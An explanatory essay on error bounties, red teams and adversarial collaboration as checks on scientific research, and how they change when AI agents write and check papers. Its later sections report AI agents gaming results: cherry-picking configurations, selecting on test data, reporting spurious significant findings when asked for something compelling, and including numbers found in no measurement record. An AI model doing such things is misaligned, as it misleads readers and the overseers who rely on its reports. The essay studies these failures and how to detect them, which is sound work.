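# Error bounties, red teams and adversarial collaboration as checks on research produced by AI agents

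## Errors in research and who looks for them

Error bounties, red teams and adversarial collaborations are ways of organising criticism of scientific research. A bounty pays people for the mistakes they find in a paper, a red team is a group of critics who try to find flaws in one piece of work, and in an adversarial collaboration researchers with opposing views design a study together. All three were developed for research that people produce and check. AI systems now run experiments and write papers too, and other AI systems look for the errors, so some of the conditions these methods relied on may no longer hold.

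Without such arrangements, finding an error depends a good deal on luck. The best-known example comes from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard published "Growth in a Time of Debt", which sorted the post-war years of 20 advanced economies by public debt relative to GDP. Growth averaged roughly 3 to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was above. Politicians who wanted to cut spending made heavy use of the result. Paul Ryan's budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth.

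Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to replicate the paper for an econometrics class. Krudy (2013) reported in *How a student took on eminent economists on debt issue* that Herndon expected to reproduce the numbers and then dispute what they implied, but he could not reproduce them. The data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website did not include the exact series, years and methods behind the paper. Herndon asked for their working spreadsheet, which they sent in April 2013. He found a formula that averaged only rows 30 to 44, although the list of countries continued to row 49, so the calculation left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

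With his teachers, Herndon worked out what the average should have been. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, put it at 2.2%. The row error is the part everyone remembers, though on their accounting it did rather little by itself:

| Departure from the full data with every country-year weighted equally | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
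|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Row error only | 1.9% |
| Omission of some early post-war years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus one miscopied figure | −0.1% |

Most of the distortion came from the omissions and the weighting combined. The omissions removed four of New Zealand's five high-debt years and left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and the weighting counted that single year as much as Britain's 19. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the row error, denied that they had left out data selectively, and maintained that their central message stood.

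If Herndon had picked another paper for his class, the error might still be undiscovered. "We cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors," the psychologist Malte Elson says of this case in Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors*. He later co-founded ERROR, a project that pays reviewers to check highly cited papers.

Any check on research needs a producer, the person or agent whose work is examined; an error hunter, who looks for errors in it; and an adjudicator, who decides whether a reported error is real and how serious it is. In 2013 nobody was officially the adjudicator. Robert Pollin, one of Herndon's teachers, told Krudy that he first assumed the student must be wrong, and was convinced only after pressing him for about a month. So even a plain spreadsheet mistake took time to confirm, and the two sides never agreed on how much it mattered.

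### Kinds of error

Errors differ in how hard they are to find and how hard they are to judge once found. A slip is a failure to do what one meant to do. The wrong row range is a slip, and so is the miscopied figure in the table's last line, where New Zealand's −7.6% became −7.9%. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* gives more mundane examples, such as a forgotten colon in a program or the wrong value pasted from another paper. A slip may stay hidden for years, but once it is found there is usually little to argue about.

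Faulty analysis is harder to judge because the calculation works as its author intended, but the method is wrong. Herndon and his co-authors call the equal weighting of countries inappropriate. They also concede that successive years in one country resemble each other, so Britain's 19 years may not deserve 19 times the weight of New Zealand's one. An adjudicator has to know some statistics to rule on that, and two competent adjudicators could well disagree.

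Data can also fail to support a conclusion even when every number is right. A recession lowers growth and pushes up debt, so a table of growth rates by debt level cannot show on its own that debt slows growth. Ryan's budget plan nonetheless described the Harvard result as "conclusive empirical evidence" of a negative effect.

The remaining kind of error arises when a producer games the measure of success by choosing what to run, keep or report according to how good the score looks. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a mild commercial version. An A/B experiment compares two versions of a product on live users. The experimenters wanted positive results and had an AI agent to help with the analysis. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. The readings that are left may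 all be accurate, but they mislead because the reason for keeping them is unstated. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

Recall and precision measure how well an error hunter does. Recall is the share of the errors present that the hunter finds, and precision is the share of the hunter's reports that are real errors. Suppose a paper contains 10 errors and a hunter files 20 reports, 6 of which identify different real errors. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/20, or 30%. A more cautious hunter who files 5 reports and finds 4 of the errors has 40% recall and 80% precision. The choice between them depends largely on how much time the adjudicator has, since the first hunter files 14 false alarms and the second files one. Nobody knows how many errors a real paper contains, so researchers measure recall by planting errors and counting how many the hunter finds.

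### How the three checks divide the work

An error bounty pays for each error that an adjudicator confirms, and usually pays more for serious errors. The idea comes from software companies such as Microsoft and Google, which reward outsiders who report security holes. A bounty would give someone like Herndon, who checked a paper for a class assignment, a financial reason to look for errors. It also makes someone formally responsible for deciding which reported errors are real.

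A red team examines one piece of research and has access to the data, code and other materials behind it. Whoever recruits the team can look for skills the producer lacks. Herndon asked for the spreadsheet only after several failed attempts at replication, but a red team would have it from the start.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who hold rival views agree on a study and write down in advance what each view predicts. Each side both produces the research and looks for errors in it, and much of the arguing is over before the data come in.

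### An agent that tries twenty configurations

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps (ideas, code, experiments, write-up) with little human direction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires that the system, rather than a human, select the next action in at least one stage of the research process. Such an agent can make any of the errors above. Gaming the measure deserves a worked example because it is easy for an agent to do and hard for outsiders to detect.

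Suppose an agent is asked to raise a model's score on a test. It tries 20 configurations of the training program, none of which has any true effect. Because the test is noisy, each configuration's measured gain over the existing model is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one point. The agent writes a paper about the configuration with the largest measured gain and leaves out the other 19.

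Any one configuration has an expected gain of zero. The largest of $n$ such draws does not. Its expected value is

$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. This comes to 1.16 points for 5 configurations, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. The agent can thus expect to report a "gain" of about 1.9 points that consists entirely of noise. (Independence matters here. If the measured gains have a correlation of 0.5, as they would if the agent compared every configuration with one equally noisy baseline run, the figure falls to about 1.3.)

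A reader who believes that the agent tried only one configuration would see 1.9 points as decent evidence, because a useless configuration would reach it only about 3% of the time, below the 5% significance threshold used in many fields. But the best of 20 useless configurations would reach it with probability $1-(1-0.029)^{20}$, or about 44%.

The paper may contain no false statements. It describes the configuration accurately, the code runs, and anyone who repeats the run on the same test with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) gets the same 1.9 points. Unlike Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, in which Herndon found a wrong formula, the final program has no wrong line. To discover the flaw, a hunter has to repeat the experiment with fresh data or read the run log, which records everything the agent did, including the runs it left out of the paper. These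 logs are often missing. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and his co-authors examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Some AI research agents use test results to choose which of their experiments to take forward, although good practice is to choose on training and validation results and use the test data only once, at the end. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined this choice in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system sets of five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the reversal and chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose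 from 1% to 10%. A language model asked to tell papers with this flaw from papers without it was right 53.5% of the time from the paper alone, where guessing gives 50%, and 70% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Those systems date from 2025, but newer models still have the problem. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas a single test fixed in advance would produce one about 5% of the time. Some agents corrected for having run several tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had also decided which tests to count after looking at the data.

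Instructing an agent to find something compelling can encourage it to misrepresent its results, and an agent with a different brief may do better. But in the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), investigators read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. Of 11 survey respondents, 7 had expected the agent to p-hack (try analyses until one looks significant) or cherry-pick. Two cases cannot establish how common the behaviour is, but they are evidence against assuming that every agent's paper reports the best of 20 attempts.

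### What depends on people

Some features of these checks depend on both the producer and the error hunter being human. A detailed error report takes a person hours to write, which restrains human bounty hunters because few will spend that time on a claim they think is worthless. An agent can write one with almost no effort, but somebody still has to judge it. Producers have lost a similar restraint. *Learnings and Pitfalls* notes that the hours of analyst time required used to limit the search for a favourable result, and that this limit is gone.

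Red teams rely on the tendency of people with different training to overlook different things, but two agents built on the same language model might overlook the same things. Human adversarial collaborators have usually defended their views in public and stand to lose something if a prediction fails. It is far from clear that an agent instructed to defend a hypothesis has anything comparable at stake.

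Using agents also allows a check that is impossible with people. Unlike Reinhart and Rogoff in 2010, an agent can start again from the same state with slightly different data, as often as someone will pay for it, to show whether it makes the same choices. Gunsilius and colleagues build a correction on this. They draw smaller samples from the original data and separate those in which the agent's chosen analysis looks at least as favourable as it first did from those in which it looks worse. Then they rerun the agent on both groups. If it picks the same analysis more often on the favourable samples, the results influenced its choice. To correct for this, they multiply the reported p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) by the ratio of the frequency on the favourable samples to the overall frequency.

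In the 20-configuration example, the agent would select a given configuration 5% of the time overall, but about 77% of the time when that configuration showed a gain of 1.9 points or more. The ratio of these rates is about 15, and multiplying the misleading 3% by it gives 44%, the same answer a complete run log would have given. This is an ideal case. In practice, the method takes many reruns and needs an agent that repeats the same analysis often enough to count. An agent told only to find something interesting may never pick the same analysis twice.

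## Error bounties in human science

Besides a payout rule and an adjudicator, an error bounty needs a scope (which papers are open to checking and which kinds of mistake count) and some arrangement about the producer's consent. Consent matters a lot in science because the data and code behind a paper often exist only on the producer's computer, and without them an error hunter can examine little beyond the text.

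### Bounties on one's own papers

Consent is not an obstacle when people offer to pay for errors found in their own work. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has done this for decades, usually paying $2.56 to the first reader who reports an error in one of his books. The psychologist Ruben Arslan, who later helped found the ERROR project, came up with a similar scheme before he had heard of Knuth's.

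Arslan had first tried asking for criticism without paying for it. He put an anonymous form on his website and received a single submission, though it was a good one and led to a published erratum. He then set aside €2,500, half of a fellowship for open-science projects, to pay for errors in his work. Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, offered these rewards:

| Error | Reward |
|---|---|
| Typo or omitted citation | A beer |
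| Analysis that others cannot reproduce as it stands, for example because the code needs fiddling to run | €10 |
| Coding error that changes a number in the supplement | €10 |
| Result that is not robust, for example because a reasonable extra variable would substantially alter it | €20 |
| Coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
| Better statistical model or test that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
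| Coding error that changes a conclusion in the paper | €200 |
| Coding error that changes the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |

The prices depend on more than how serious an error is. Arslan grants that a missing citation can be a bad mistake, but he pays only a beer for it because he wants to avoid long arguments about what he should have cited. The same thinking may explain why he pays twice as much for a coding error that changes a conclusion as for a better statistical model that changes one. Anyone can rerun the corrected code and see the number change, but statisticians can disagree about which model is better. Errors in preprints (drafts that researchers post before a journal publishes them) earn more than errors in published papers because Arslan can still fix them easily.

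Other rules limit payouts, because six errors of the most expensive kind would nearly exhaust the budget. Arslan counts each type of error only once. One person can claim for at most five items, and anyone who reports an error someone else has already reported gets only a beer.

Under these terms, Arslan produces the work, judges the error reports and pays the bounties. He promised either to pay within two months or to argue why the report was wrong, and to post a public note in every case. A hunter who still disagreed would have nowhere to appeal. This is tolerable when at most €400 is at stake and the producer has volunteered to have his errors made public, but it would be a poor way to check a producer who had not volunteered.

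### How the ERROR project works

Checking other people's papers takes more organisation. The ERROR project (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) began at the University of Bern in February 2024 under Elson, Arslan and Ian Hussey, who studies how scientists do research. It selects psychology papers published in respected journals since January 2015 that researchers keep citing, because errors in those papers can do the most damage.

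The team then writes to the authors for permission. It needs data and code that only they can provide, Nature Careers reported in August 2024. Asking first also makes the project easier for other researchers to tolerate, Elson wrote in a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog as *The ERROR project* (2025). Authors who agree commit to acting on the outcome where the project recommends it, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page.

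Next the team looks for a reviewer with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The reviewer examines the code, statistics and citations, and checks whether the code does what the paper describes. The project passes messages between reviewer and authors and decides how severe each finding is. Unlike Arslan's own scheme, ERROR therefore has an adjudicator who did not write the paper.

ERROR pays reviewers a base fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs even if they find nothing. It adds bonuses of up to 2,500 francs, with the largest for errors that lead to a retraction or a major correction. Authors receive 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. Software bounties usually pay nothing for an unsuccessful search. Because ERROR pays a base fee, it also gets reports on papers that turn out to be sound.

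The budget is 250,000 francs over four years for about 100 papers, or 2,500 francs a paper. A paper with no errors costs up to 1,500 francs (1,000 for the reviewer and 500 for the authors), and a paper that earns the maximum bonus costs up to 3,750. If every paper cost one of these two amounts, the budget would cover 100 papers as long as no more than about 44 of them earned the maximum. This excludes salaries for the people who find the reviewers, chase the authors and grade the errors.

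### The first review

ERROR published its first review in May 2024. It covered a paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa who had known Elson at college, and was written by Russell Poldrack, a Stanford psychologist who works on similar questions. *Prepotent motor activity and inhibitory control demands* (Wessel, 2018) examined the go/no-go task, in which people respond to one stimulus and hold back when they see another. Psychologists use the task to measure self-control, but it can do so only if people feel a strong urge to respond on the "no-go" trials, where they should hold back. Wessel found that many common versions do not reliably produce that urge, which requires no-go trials to be rarer than the others and trials to follow one another closely. In his review of the literature, about 40% of studies used unsuitable settings.

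Poldrack focused on that literature review and checked 10% of its papers. The Transmitter reports that he found a coding mistake in one figure, some relevant papers that Wessel's search had missed, and some values that Wessel had copied incorrectly. None of these affected the results. Poldrack said the work was more fun than ordinary peer review because he only had to check closely whether what Wessel had done was correct, without picking apart the design or the interpretation.

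Checking only a tenth of the papers limits the share of errors found, however careful the checker is. If ten copying errors were scattered at random over a long list of papers, someone who checked a random tenth of the list without overlooking anything would find one error on average and would miss all ten about 35% of the time. ERROR could get a fuller check only by raising the fee or asking for more work for the same fee.

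When Wessel, the author, heard about the mistakes, he had his trainees recheck every paper in the literature review. They found more errors but also made new ones. Wessel reported the errors to the journal's editor, who decided they did not warrant a correction.

Wessel also estimated how likely it was that mistakes remained. One calculation gave a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error and never caught it. Double-checking misses such errors because comparing two people's entries exposes a mistake only when the entries differ. His other calculation, a simulation, gave a 96% chance that at least one error of any kind remained in the data set after ERROR's review.

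Neither figure is the chance that the paper's conclusion is wrong. Both are chances of *at least one* error, and these get large quickly as a data set grows. If $N$ values each have a small, independent chance $q$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-Nq},$$

where $Nq$ is the expected number of errors. A data set of 1,000 values that is 99.7% accurate would have a 95% chance of containing an error somewhere. Run backwards, the formula turns 96% into an expected 3.2 errors and 52% into an expected 0.7. (The conversion is rough, since real errors are not independent and Wessel's two calculations may rest on different assumptions.) Three wrong entries would hardly disturb a finding about 40% of a literature. A single wrong entry could matter much more in a spreadsheet like Reinhart and Rogoff's.

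### Four reviews

To reach 100 papers in four years, ERROR would have to publish a review about every two weeks. In August 2024, Hussey expected three more reviews in September, which would have brought the total to four. Elson still gave the total as four in a letter to Gelman in July 2025. The project was then 17 months into its 48 and, at an even pace, would have published about 35 reviews.

One of the four found what ERROR classes as a major error. The paper, by Eric Hehman and colleagues, reported in 2018 that police use lethal force more disproportionately in regions with stronger racial biases. Will Lowe reviewed it, and in January 2025 ERROR (2025) announced that the error affected a core conclusion and recommended that the authors seek a correction. ERROR passed on a comment from one scientist, who thought it sounded like the common mistake of trying to control for population by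 dividing the outcome by it. If so, this was faulty analysis rather than a slip, and harder to adjudicate than Wessel's copied numbers. The authors took it well, and other scientists held up Hehman's public response as a model.

Finding one major error in four papers gives almost no information about the error rate in the literature, because a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from under 1% to about 81%. The four papers are not a random sample either. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers, and authors had agreed to a review of only 17. Most of the other authors did not answer. Some had lost their data, and some said that the law prevented them from sharing it. Authors who agree are probably more careful than average, or at least have kept their files. Wessel also helped to choose which of his papers ERROR would check, and wanted one that he had written alone so that no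 former student without a permanent job would share the blame.

### Where the case for paying breaks down

The case for an error bounty rests on four claims: that published papers contain many errors, that few people look for them because the work is poorly rewarded, that money will bring in more people to look, and that somebody will correct the record once they find an error.

Elson expects most published research to contain at least some errors. Nobody yet knows how many papers contain an error serious enough to change a conclusion, and finding out is one of ERROR's aims.

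Error hunting also seems to be badly rewarded. The University of Bern's page describes it as work with little to gain and much to lose, for both the hunter and the author. People with the technical skill for it are often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the authors they criticise may later sit on a hiring committee. Poldrack, a professor at Stanford, was in a much safer position.

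That money will bring in enough hunters is the claim that has done worst so far. The shortage of willing authors explains part of the slow progress, but 17 authors had agreed by August 2024 and ERROR had published only four reviews eleven months later. The team was already describing reviewers as hard to find. Hussey thinks a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because the job requires a sense of which errors are likely. He began teaching a master's course in error detection in 2023 to enlarge the pool, which is a sensible response to a shortage of skill but a slow one. (Some of the delay may have come after the team had found a reviewer. It counted 12 reviews as under way in mid-2024.)

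Wessel imagined a postdoctoral researcher on $58,000 a year who receives $1,000 to look for a bug in a prominent paper. The fee is about four and a half days' pay, which is not insultingly low, and Wessel thought it could work. But it does little to protect the postdoc from an offended senior colleague, and the search takes time from writing papers, which postdocs need to get hired.

Evidence from ordinary peer review is slightly more hopeful. *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?*, a blog post from May 2026, describes trials in which journals paid reviewers and received good reports faster, but it expresses doubt that payment would work at scale. Payment can make people who have agreed to review finish sooner without increasing the number of people able to review.

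### Public money and larger rewards

Perhaps the sums are too small. In *Bounty Hunters for Science*, Chris Said (2025) argues for much stronger incentives, at least for exposing fraud. Said points to short sellers, investors who profit when a company's shares fall. Some who were betting against the maker of an Alzheimer's drug paid the scientist who uncovered problems in 20 papers by a researcher whose work lay behind the drug. The usual academic rewards had not produced that investigation.

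The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. Said wants the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, to run a programme modelled on this one. The office's budget is about $15 million a year, and he would add at least $1 million for rewards and a full-time administrator. The reward would depend on what the informant stood to lose, so a student who reported a supervisor would get more than a stranger would.

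The proposal solves the consent problem, since a government office would not have to ask a suspected fraudster for permission. Its funding is less convincing. At ERROR's budget of 2,500 francs a paper, an extra million dollars would pay for roughly 350 reviews, before the administrator's salary, but only a handful of rewards large enough to make up for a lost career. The Securities and Exchange Commission can afford its payments because they are a share of the fines. Scientists are not fined for honest errors, so a bounty for finding those errors has to come out of a research budget. ERROR said in December 2025 that it could not compete with the million-dollar bounties that whistleblowers sometimes receive.

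Elson hopes that research funders will pay for reviews of the work they support. He argues that they lose twice when research is wrong, once on the flawed project and again on the better one they could have funded. He has discussed the idea with the German research foundation DFG and with the Volkswagen Foundation. ERROR set out to learn whether such reviews would save money, which remains an open question. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues list what the calculation has to include: the running costs of the reviews, the cost of leaving papers unchecked, further grants that build on flawed results, and the ideas that went unfunded. Only the running costs are easy to measure. The project had finished four reviews by mid-2025, which gave it little data for estimating the rest.

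### After somebody finds an error

A bounty can pay for an error report, but a journal usually decides whether the paper's readers will hear about it. In *Error Report #3*, Hussey (2025) describes finding apparent errors in a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) from 2015 with 152 citations. He asked the journal to open an integrity investigation. The editor declined, but put his report through peer review and published it. This is better than not publishing the report, but people who read only the original paper may never see it.

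Medicine has a worse case. ERROR drew attention to a *BMJ* article whose authors had warned journals in 2019 of serious concerns about 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, the journals had retracted 22. Another 135 had not been retracted and had been cited 1,989 times in systematic reviews, clinical guidelines and consensus statements. Not every concern has to end in a retraction, but a bounty that paid for all 172 reports would have led to few visible corrections.

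ERROR and Arslan both try to settle in advance how errors will be corrected. ERROR asks authors for a commitment before the review starts, and Arslan promises to begin the correction process himself. This advantage depends on the authors' consent, so a bounty on the work of unwilling authors would lack it.

### When agents write the papers and look for the errors

Much of what has held ERROR back comes from the way human careers work. An agent that looks for errors does not need a recommendation letter from the person it criticises, and it can start on another paper as soon as it has finished the last. The project's University of Bern page already names automation as part of the main strategy for sustaining error detection in the long run. If agents are good enough at the task, the shortage of error hunters will end, and whether money can bring in more of them will depend on the price of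 computing.

The adjudicator then becomes the bottleneck, because they have to review every report. Arslan's limit of five items per person would not keep the number of reports down, because someone with several agents can file under as many names as they like.

Error hunters still need consent when an AI agent wrote the paper, but it comes from the agent's operator. Unlike the agent, the operator can have a reputation to defend and can ignore an e-mail for months. A company may also guard its code and run logs more closely than psychologists guard their data. An operator that wants the check can open every paper the agent has written, or a random sample of them. This would remove the bias that comes from relying on 17 willing authors out of 134. If hunters checked 100 randomly chosen papers and adjudicators confirmed major errors in 25, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17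 to 35%, which is narrow enough to be useful.

An objection that ERROR could reasonably dismiss becomes more serious when agents write the papers. A commenter on Gelman's blog asked what would stop an author from making mistakes on purpose, tipping off a friend and splitting the bounty. ERROR's organisers replied that the author would have to hide an error in an important paper and wait years for citations to build up, for a few thousand francs. They also do not let authors nominate their own papers or choose the reviewer. But an agent can write a paper quickly and has no career to ruin. If a bounty covered new papers by agents, one person could use one agent to plant errors and another to report them, and collect straight away. The rule against self-nomination would then matter much more than it does in psychology, and enforcing it would require knowing who operates each agent.

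Correcting the record could be the easiest part to improve. An operator can tell an agent to fix the code, rerun the analysis and replace the paper, without having to persuade co-authors or overcome embarrassment. But the replacement also needs checking. Wessel's trainees introduced new mistakes while removing old ones, and an agent that reruns a whole analysis has many more opportunities to do the same.

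## Red teams that attack a manuscript

LaPlume's *Red Teams* traces the name to a military practice in which a red team attacks something and a blue team defends it.

Members of a red team are paid to examine one paper, with access to its data, code and materials, and their only task is to find faults. Peer reviewers also criticise one paper at a time, but they usually work unpaid and from the manuscript alone, and editors ask them whether the result is new and important as well as whether it is right.

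An open bounty like Arslan's invites everybody and pays only the people who find something. If no reports arrive, the paper may be sound, or nobody may have read it. Arslan made this comparison himself in *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team*, a 2020 post on Gelman's blog: whoever organises a red team knows how many people looked, while he probably hears only from those who find errors. The fee buys that knowledge because it pays for the critics' time even if they find nothing. (With its base fee and single reviewer, ERROR is rather like a red team of one.)

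### The Red Team Challenge

In May 2020 Arslan, the psychologist Daniël Lakens and their colleagues Leo Tiokhin and Nicholas Coles tested whether the idea was practical. Coles and three co-authors volunteered a manuscript they were ready to submit. They had studied whether people who smile feel happier because of the smile itself or because somebody has told them that smiling makes people happy.

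The organisers advertised for critics, and 22 people volunteered. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) reports that the organisers drew five at random, one for each area: research on emotion, design and methods, statistics, computational reproducibility (whether the code produces the reported numbers), and a "wildcard" for any other skill. Each critic received $200 and had three weeks. The organisers also promised a donation to charity for every critical problem found, with Arslan as the neutral arbiter.

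The five critics filed 107 reports. Arslan read them along with the authors' responses and counted 18 unique critical issues, of which five were major. The donations came to $660, mostly for the major issues. Those five were:

- two limitations of a key experimental manipulation, which the authors had not known about
- a poorly designed and poorly described power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs)
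- a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplement
- missing information about the sample

The authors could easily correct the misreported test, but the limitations of the manipulation are much worse because no rewriting can repair an experiment that has already taken place. *Successful test with 'red team' for criticism on research plan*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine, Cursor, describes one of the critics' objections, that the people who instructed the participants knew what the study was meant to show, which can influence the result. Coles and his co-authors decided not to submit the manuscript and began a new study to deal with some of the criticisms.

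The wildcard critic was Tiago Lubiana, a doctoral student in bioinformatics who had never reviewed a paper for a journal. Lubiana (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)*, says that he knew no psychology and concentrated on the code, which was better than most of the code he had seen in biology. But because he was being paid, he writes, "I had to find something." He filed 11 reports, many of them about things like clearer variable names, and Arslan judged one to be major. Lubiana felt obliged to find problems even though his fee did not depend on it, so a flat fee does not entirely remove the temptation to pad a report.

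Lubiana also mentions that the median critic filed 11 reports. The three least prolific critics therefore filed at most 33 of the 107 reports, and the other two filed at least 74. An organiser who recruits a team of five may be relying on one or two people for most of the reports, though a longer list of reports is not necessarily better.

### What one case can show

Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that red teaming a manuscript is feasible, which is about as much as one uncontrolled case can show. Ordinary reviewers didn't review the same manuscript, so we can't tell whether they would have found the same problems. The team's recall is also unknown because nobody had planted errors in the manuscript. The five major issues the team found could be all there were, or a small part. The manuscript also came from one of the organisers, who wanted criticism and took it graciously.

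Still, the authors were about to submit and then decided to collect new data, which takes far more work than changing a few sentences. That is good evidence that the criticism mattered to this paper, though it doesn't show what a red team would do for the average one.

The trial also cost less than one might expect, with stipends and donations totalling $1,660. Ordinary refereeing can cost well over $1,000 a paper, according to a guess on Gelman's blog that counts the time of three referees and two editors. The critics spent an average of twelve hours each, according to Cursor, so the stipend worked out at about $17 an hour. One commenter on the blog worried that such a low fee might put off experts who would have helped for nothing. The organisers still had 22 volunteers for five places, whereas ERROR has struggled to find reviewers. But ERROR needs a suitable specialist for each of about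 100 papers, while the Challenge had to fill its five places only once, and one of them was open to almost any skill.

The organisers considered making the critics co-authors but decided against it, because critics might hold back if severe criticism could make the paper unpublishable and lose them their authorship. In interviews afterwards, the critics did not think they deserved authorship, and several saw no career value in it. They mostly enjoyed finding problems for decent pay, and the donations were not a strong motive.

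Lakens and Tiokhin think a red team should ideally join a project before any data exist and criticise each step. They used a finished manuscript only because following a study from the beginning would have taken too long for a first trial. The result supports their view, because the authors could have avoided the faults in the manipulation if they had heard about them earlier. But a critic who has helped to shape the design is less likely to see its flaws, and may feel some of the loyalty that the organisers wanted to avoid by ruling out co-authorship. A project with enough resources might recruit one group for the design and another for the manuscript.

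After the trial, the organisers turned the idea into a paid service, Red Team Market. Tiokhin told Hobma and Gaillard in *JOTE in Conversation* that the service completed some projects and made a profit, but not enough to employ anyone part-time. It stopped in 2022 when he changed careers and nobody could take over. He does not think the concept was at fault. He had hoped that journals would also pay red teams to audit random samples of their papers, which would have reached authors who did not want the criticism.

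### Critics inside the agent's own pipeline

Developers of research agents can have a critic for every paper because the critic is another run of a language model. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, describe an agent that goes through 23 stages from an idea to a finished paper. They argue that a single model tends to confirm its own hypotheses because nothing in the set-up gives it a reason to disprove them. So they assign critical roles at two points. Before the experiments, an Innovator, a Pragmatist and a Contrarian debate which hypotheses to test. Afterwards a second panel examines the results:

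- The Optimist picks out the strong findings.
- The Skeptic questions statistical significance and looks for other explanations.
- The Methodologist checks whether the work is reproducible and whether information from the test data has leaked into training.

Another agent, the synthesiser, combines their views into an assessment that separates supported claims from unsupported ones. The pipeline then continues, repeats the experiment with changes, or goes back for a new hypothesis.

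Liu and colleagues tested what the debates contribute by running the agent with and without them on ten machine-learning topics. They ran each version three times per topic and kept the best paper. Without the debates, the average quality score fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10, and the number of papers that reached the acceptance mark of 5 fell from three to one. The drop in the average is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but ten topics are too few to say much about acceptance. The test also removed both panels at once, so some or all of the benefit may have come from the Pragmatist, who throws out infeasible ideas before the experiments, rather than from the Skeptic.

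The score may also be a poor measure of soundness. When the developers removed the check that traces every number in a paper to a logged measurement, in the same experiment, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of the five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. If invented numbers can help a paper get accepted, a higher score is weak evidence that the panel catches errors.

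In one of the ten topics, the agent compared eight methods of cross-validation (repeatedly splitting a small data set to estimate how well a model will do on new data). All eight came out with exactly zero bias and zero variance, so the experiment did not distinguish between them. An automatic check detected that the conditions were identical and issued a warning, but the run continued and the agent wrote its paper. The check on the numbers passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements. The final quality gate marked it down to 4 out of 10, but by then there was nothing useful to report.

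In another run on this topic, the developers added guidance like that of a human expert, including an instruction to make sure that the methods gave different results. That run produced a usable comparison and scored 8. The guidance followed a script instead of coming from live experts, but the developers varied its timing across the ten topics, which bears on when critics should join:

| Stages with scripted guidance | Topics with a valid paper | Average quality |
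|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 4.03 |
| Before the experiments only | 8 of 10 | 4.28 |
| After the experiments only | 6 of 10 | 5.08 |
| Both | 8 of 10 | 7.27 |

Late guidance could stop the agent from claiming too much, but it could not supply evidence that the experiment had failed to produce. This fits what happened to Coles's manuscript. Early guidance alone did surprisingly little, however, so joining early does not seem to be a substitute for checking the finished work. (The averages cover different sets of topics, and the smaller differences may mean nothing.)

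### The case for adversarial experiments

The Skeptic on that panel comments on existing results. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should run new analyses designed to make the claim fail.

They begin their argument with a difference between software and science. An agent that writes a program can run it, and every failed test rules out a wrong version. An agent that analyses a fixed data set gets no such correction. It can try other statistical models, exclude different people or adjust for other variables, but each attempt adds another plausible explanation without ruling out the earlier ones. Ruling them out requires new measurements from an experiment for which the competing explanations predict different results.

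To illustrate the danger, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no association. The first agent found that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (p = 0.0006), while the second found essentially no association (p = 0.855).

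The two results conflict less than they appear to. The second agent gave its estimate per 1 nmol/L. Per 10 nmol/L, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first. The agents also had different instructions on method. The first was to use the survey's weights and adjust for a long list of characteristics, and the second was to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. The demonstration shows that an agent can produce the finding its operator wants through defensible choices, but it is less convincing evidence that the data support opposite conclusions.

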